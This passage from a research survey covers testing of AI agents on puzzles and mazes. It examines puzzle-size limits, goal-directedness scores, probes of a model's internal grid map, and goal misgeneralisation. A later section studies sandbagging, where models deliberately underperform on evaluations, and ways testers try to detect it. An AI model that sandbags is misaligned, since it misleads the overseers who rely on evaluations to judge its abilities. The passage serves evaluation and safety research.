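| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solves 14 and 16 checkers almost every time but never solves 15 or 17. Neither a steady error rate nor a fixed limit on length would produce this pattern. A tester who tried only even sizes would see no drop up to 16, and one who tried only odd sizes would put the limit below 15.

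The hard steps also differ between models, so the puzzle alone does not explain them. In GPT-5.2, a correct first move made the following moves much more reliable. This may be why GPT-5.2 sometimes did better when it could make any number of moves in one answer. It could start from an easy position and then get through steps that it failed when they came first in an answer.

### Small networks trained on the same puzzles

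It is unclear how often these puzzles appeared in the training data of commercial language models. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* by training small models themselves. Their benchmark, RecurrReason, contains 10,817 versions of the four Apple puzzles, each with a shortest solution found by breadth-first search. They trained the models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. The models generated solutions one position at a time, and an attempt failed if it took more than twice the optimal number of moves.

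The best model was T5, a language model with 60 million weights, already trained on ordinary text. In Blocks World it solved 97 per cent of new puzzles within the training range and 81 per cent of larger ones. Its success rate fell gradually, to 84 per cent at sizes 8 and 9 and 75 per cent at size 10. On the other three puzzles, no model solved more than 0.1 per cent of the larger versions.

Mannem and colleagues attribute the difference partly to solution length, because errors accumulate over more moves. Length can't explain the results on River Crossing, where every model scored zero even within the training range. Its solutions in that range average 3.5 moves by the benchmark's counts, compared with 5.9 in Blocks World. Their other explanation fits better, which is that a model only has to check the top of a block's stack to tell whether the block can move, while a safe crossing depends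 on where everyone is.

The models also failed in different ways as the puzzles got larger. After training on Blocks World puzzles, GPT-2, the other language model in the study, solved 21 to 25 per cent of those within the training range and none of the larger ones. Within the range, 80 to 92 per cent of its failures were loops of legal moves, while on larger puzzles more than 91 per cent were illegal moves. It had apparently learned the rules only for the sizes it trained on, and had not learned how to reach the goal.

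### Which limits have moved

In April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of all tasks and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main model in the Apple study, usually broke down between the first and third difficulty levels on the harder kinds of puzzle.

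No model was best on every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but solved logic problems up to the sixth level. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube tasks but failed early in several other puzzles.

The study reports sudden collapses, but it defines the collapse threshold as the point where success falls fastest. Every falling curve has such a point, so this method would find a collapse in almost any data. The researchers expected a model that really reasons to decline gradually, but in the Tower of Hanoi, as we saw earlier, even a constant error rate produces a steep drop. They also set the token budget high enough for the easier levels and didn't raise it for the harder ones, so output limits may have caused some of the failures.

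Some of the original limits have moved. Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve the three-pair River Crossing puzzle in 2025. In Checker Jumping, the limit rose from about four checkers of each colour to at least 17 for GPT-5.2, although that model had the strategy in its prompt and the help of LEAD. The limit of about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi lasted longer, but it disappears if the model may write and run a program, because the same few lines of code work for any number of disks. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may also get further without tools.

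Tools can also help a model without solving the puzzle for it. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of logic puzzle, such as Sudoku. Models either gave the whole solution at once or used tools to make moves, check the board for broken rules and start again. On 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 attempted both ways at its highest reasoning setting, the tools raised its success rate from 20.2 to 56.0 per cent. Feedback helped here, whereas the older models in the Tower of Hanoi kept getting stuck in loops. But the puzzles and models differ, and Waugh's tools showed the model which rule it had broken and where.

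Waugh also found that the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty. It explained 9 per cent of the variation, while how far a computer can compress the written solution explained 39 per cent. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi, for example, can run to thousands of moves but follows from a very short rule.

The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3 per cent of Waugh's puzzles in a single answer without extra reasoning, and 27 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. But *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that long reasoning causes failures on puzzles about rearranging objects. A standard search solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second, and the paper recommends using tools for them.

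Newer models also don't always spend less effort on harder tasks. *TuringSpace* (2026) compared ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out bots. The stronger models thought longer on the hardest quarter of the tasks than on the easiest, while the weaker ones spent almost the same time thinking on both. Those tasks may not have been hard enough to make the stronger models give up.

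### Designing a fairer test

A tester should run a solver on every level before testing any model on it. This finds the impossible levels and gives the optimal reward for the others. The tester can keep a few impossible levels if the prompt allows "no solution" as an answer and the scoring counts it as correct there.

The tester should also work out how many tokens the shortest complete answer needs, and record how each attempt ended, distinguishing illegal moves, correct but unfinished lists, unreadable answers and exhausted budgets. As the puzzles grow, unfinished lists should become more common if output length is the problem, and illegal moves should become more common if the model loses track of the puzzle.

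The prompt has to match how solutions are scored. If it requires the shortest solution, the tester should report both the success rate and the optimality rate. If any solution will do, the tester should say so in the prompt.

Size and solution length are easy to separate in the Tower of Hanoi. Eight disks have $3^8$, or 6,561, legal positions, and a breadth-first search from the goal finds how many moves away each one is. A tester can therefore keep eight disks and start the model 10, 50 or 200 moves from the goal. Random starting positions also provide many levels of the same size and make it harder for a model to recite the standard solution.

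To find out whether a model lacks the method or fails to carry it out, the tester can first ask it for a program that solves the puzzle. Next, the tester gives it a strategy that determines every move and asks for the full list of moves. Finally, the tester shows it single positions from the solution, each many times, and asks only for the next move. If the model fails on the same few positions every time, the tester should also try neighbouring sizes before calling the drop a limit, since GPT-5.2 failed with 15 checkers and succeeded with 16.

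## Telling inability from a different goal

An agent that takes 14 steps to reach a goal 10 steps away may have planned badly, or it may have misread the map and gone two cells down a blocked passage. It may also have gone two cells out of its way to pick up something it values, or wasted four steps on purpose to look less capable than it is. Regret, path-weighted success and per-action accuracy are the same in all four cases. The difference matters for safety because better planning would fix the first problem but would only help an agent with a different goal pursue that goal.

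### Comparing an agent with its own abilities

One way to separate effort from ability is to measure an agent's skills one at a time and work out how well it would do if it used them fully. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* turns this into a score:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{capable}} - V_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{capable}}$ is the expected reward of an agent with the same skills that makes full use of them. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its skills, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random play.

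In the paper's simplest task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, whose heights are between 5 and 10 centimetres. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres with one reading and 0.4 with the average of four. The researchers calculate the score in three steps:

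1. They ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many runs.
2. They simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest.
3. They compare the simulated towers with the ones the model built.

With four blocks, the best tower averages 17 centimetres and a random one 15. Suppose the simulated agent averages 16.8 and the model 16.2. The model's goal-directedness is then 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. The model falls 0.8 centimetres short of the optimum, of which 0.2 is due to limited measuring skill and 0.6 to not using the skill it has.

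Three other tasks involve splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one of them, the model also has to build the towers while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs per setting.

Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then started building after one reading of each block. In the task with random disturbances, no model did perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high goal-directedness, so they fell short mostly because they lacked ability. Regret alone would not have shown whether a model lacked ability or didn't fully use it.

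Longer prompts might also explain why models do worse on larger tasks. To test this, the researchers had the Gemini models do the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the combined task, so length wasn't the whole explanation. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below what its skills allowed.

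The same reasoning applies to mazes, where a model that sometimes errs at single junctions will fail most long routes even if it is doing its best. But the method assumes that a model tries its best on the small tasks. If it doesn't, $V_{\text{capable}}$ is too low and the score too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring for that reason, and a low score wouldn't show that this was the cause.

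### A key with no door

Testing GPT-OSS-20B across grid sizes and densities did not show whether the model was always heading for the goal. Arghal and colleagues tested this by adding a key to the grid. When the key opened a door blocking the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. In a version with no door, where the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it.

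Some of those moves would have gone towards the key by chance, since about half of random wrong moves would. The 75 per cent also comes from few moves, because 97.2 per cent of the model's actions were optimal. That accuracy is only 1.5 points lower than on the grids with a door, so a tester who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the detours.

A third version has two equally short routes, one of which has a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts, whereas an agent with no preference would do so about half the time. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key, but with only about 100 pairs of attempts, this difference could be due to chance.

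Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of how games work. If so, it may pursue keys for their own sake, or it may wrongly expect to need one. A tester could state in the prompt that the grid has no doors. If the detours stopped, a mistaken belief would be the better explanation.

### Reading the model's map

A model with a wrong picture of the grid can make bad moves even when it is trying to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues tried to recover that picture from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes the prompt. They trained a probe, here a small neural network, on activations from just before the model starts to reason. Given these activations and a cell's coordinates, the probe predicts whether the cell is a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. Its predictions for all the cells form a decoded map.

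The probe got about 70 per cent of cells right, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler linear probe. It often marked several cells around the agent and the goal, and it was less reliable on walls. Even on 15 by 15 grids, though, its best guess for the position of either the agent or the goal was less than two cells off on average.

The researchers then computed the optimal moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4 per cent on grids with few obstacles and 37.4 per cent in loop-free mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

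The 37.4 per cent match observed in mazes is weak evidence because it is only slightly higher than random wrong moves would produce. Three of the four moves in a loop-free maze are wrong, so if the decoded map favours one of those three, a random wrong move matches it a third of the time.

A bigger problem is that the errors in the map may come from the probe rather than the model. On a 7 by 7 grid, 70 per cent accuracy leaves about 15 of the 49 cells wrong. Yet nearly all the model's moves on those grids were optimal, so the model must have had better information than the decoded map contains. Across all grid sizes, its moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded one (87 against 82.5 per cent). The researchers attribute this to using only the most likely position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted better than the true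 grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, regardless of what the agent is doing.

The model also seems to choose much of its route after the point where the first probe decodes the map. A second probe, trained to predict the model's next moves, predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activations after it. We also don't know whether the model uses the information the first probe found. Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kind of position where the map had been decoded, didn't change the model's moves. Replacing them in every layer at once did, but only at other positions in the prompt. The decoded maps show that the model holds rough information about the grid, but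 we can't yet say that errors in that information caused its wrong moves.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend, typically because both goals led to the same behaviour in training. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the classic 2022 experiments. Agents learned to play CoinRun, a running and jumping game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end. Agents that had always found cheese in one corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

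Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many training levels must separate the two goals to stop agents from learning the wrong one. They trained agents on mazes with the cheese usually in the top left corner, and raised the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere from zero, through one in 100,000, to 10 per cent. When tested on mazes with the cheese away from the corner, agents given ordinary training on random levels misgeneralised until that share reached about 10 per cent. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the agent could learn to seek the dish instead, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent misgeneralisation.

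Average reward gives an agent little reason to learn the right goal when such levels are rare. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, but its regret on that one level can be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied training that makes the largest regret as small as possible:

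$$\min_\pi \max_\ell \left[ V^*(\ell) - V_\pi(\ell) \right].$$

If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value on this measure, its average reward is provably within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on any mix of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

In practice, a program searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them more often. The strongest version made random edits to the levels and used an exact solver to find the optimal reward. It largely prevented misgeneralisation in all three of the paper's tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Without the solver, the program estimated the optimum as the agent's best score so far on each level. This version did worse than ordinary training in the third task, which involved collecting keys to open chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in that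 task, so the program underestimated the optimum and therefore the regret.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the 2022 papers mostly didn't say what reward counts as low, whereas regret gives a clear reference. But high regret can't show by itself that an agent has the wrong goal, because an agent that gets lost also misses the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could tell the difference because their agents scored well on the test levels when reaching the corner counted as success. A tester who suspects a particular wrong goal should compute regret for both that goal and the intended one. A lost agent will have high regret for both, while an agent that seeks the corner will have high regret for the cheese and almost none for the corner.

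Abdel Sadek and colleagues also kept the walls and starting point of one maze fixed and moved the cheese to 122 positions. In a test like this, failures that increase with the length of the route suggest inability, while failures that increase with the cheese's distance from the corner suggest the wrong goal.

Where an agent ends up can still mislead us about its goal. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to reach any specified cell on an open 8 by 8 grid, then traced each trained policy from every starting cell. Many routes ended in a loop or stuck at a cell other than the goal. The agent got stuck because of errors in the values it had learned for each cell, not because it preferred the cell where it stopped, which earned it no reward. Similarly, a maze network that leaves loops in its answers because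 it fills dead ends has no preference for loops.

Retraining can help distinguish inability from a different goal. Dash's agents differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet their success rates ranged from 26 to 67 per cent and their routes differed sharply. A goal that the training levels encourage, such as reaching the corner, should appear in most training runs.

### Underperforming on purpose

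An agent that sandbags, or deliberately does badly, can also make the comparison with its own abilities misleading. If it holds back on the small tasks as well as the large one, it lowers the standard its score is judged against and may appear to be doing its best. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below a capability that may be unknown. A low score therefore does not establish low ability. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model made to score lower got more of the easy questions wrong than a naturally weaker model with the same score.

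Clinical psychologists use multiple-choice questions to test whether someone is faking poor memory. A person who doesn't know the answers should score near chance, so a score far below chance suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. In a maze, the equivalent would be an agent that moves away from the goal more often than a random agent would. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a score near chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

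A tester can also change what the agent stands to lose. *Propensities Please* tells a model that it will lose some of its abilities if it gets more than 10 of 20 data-analysis questions right. A tester could run the same mazes with and without such a warning. If the agent does worse with the warning, lack of skill does not explain the drop.

It is unclear how often models underperform without being told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites research in which some models did, while Arghal and colleagues describe the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal.

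### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goals objectively. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one pursuing cheese perfectly. If there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. With a second mouse in the maze, a step away from the cheese could be a mistake or a bluff.

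They also doubt that looking inside a system helps. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights couldn't identify which task each had learned. But this is weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues' probe, because two networks can store the same skill in very different weights. The probe used the activations of a single model, whose layout stays the same from one grid to the next.

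The cheese examples are less of a problem when the question is narrow. A tester who wants to know whether a mouse seeks the cheese or the corner only needs to move the cheese, and doesn't have to settle whether the mouse wants cheese or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics, and that adjusting for ability could in theory deal with some of their examples. For safety testing, a heuristic may be enough if it correctly predicts what the agent will do next.

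But prediction has limits too, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an agent chooses the best action according to its internal model of the world. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its patients, and two different internal models fit everything it has done so far. If the patients then start taking a drug that changes their blood pressure, the first treatment is better under one model and the second is better under the other, so an observer can't tell which the AI will choose. And if the AI might be pursuing a goal with no known connection to the reward we observe, we can't use its past behaviour to rule out any action in the new situation.

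Bellot and colleagues also show that observing an agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, and a tester with a level generator can create many such environments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, most of them first one object and then another. They then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair. They used three-quarters of the pairs to fit each agent's preference score for every object. In 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

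Agents trained on two objects often still favoured the colour or shape of the first, which a test with only the second object would have missed. But the objects in the remaining pairs had also appeared in the pairs used for fitting, so the result shows that the agents' preferences among those 24 objects were fairly consistent. It doesn't show what they would do with an object the testers hadn't thought to include.
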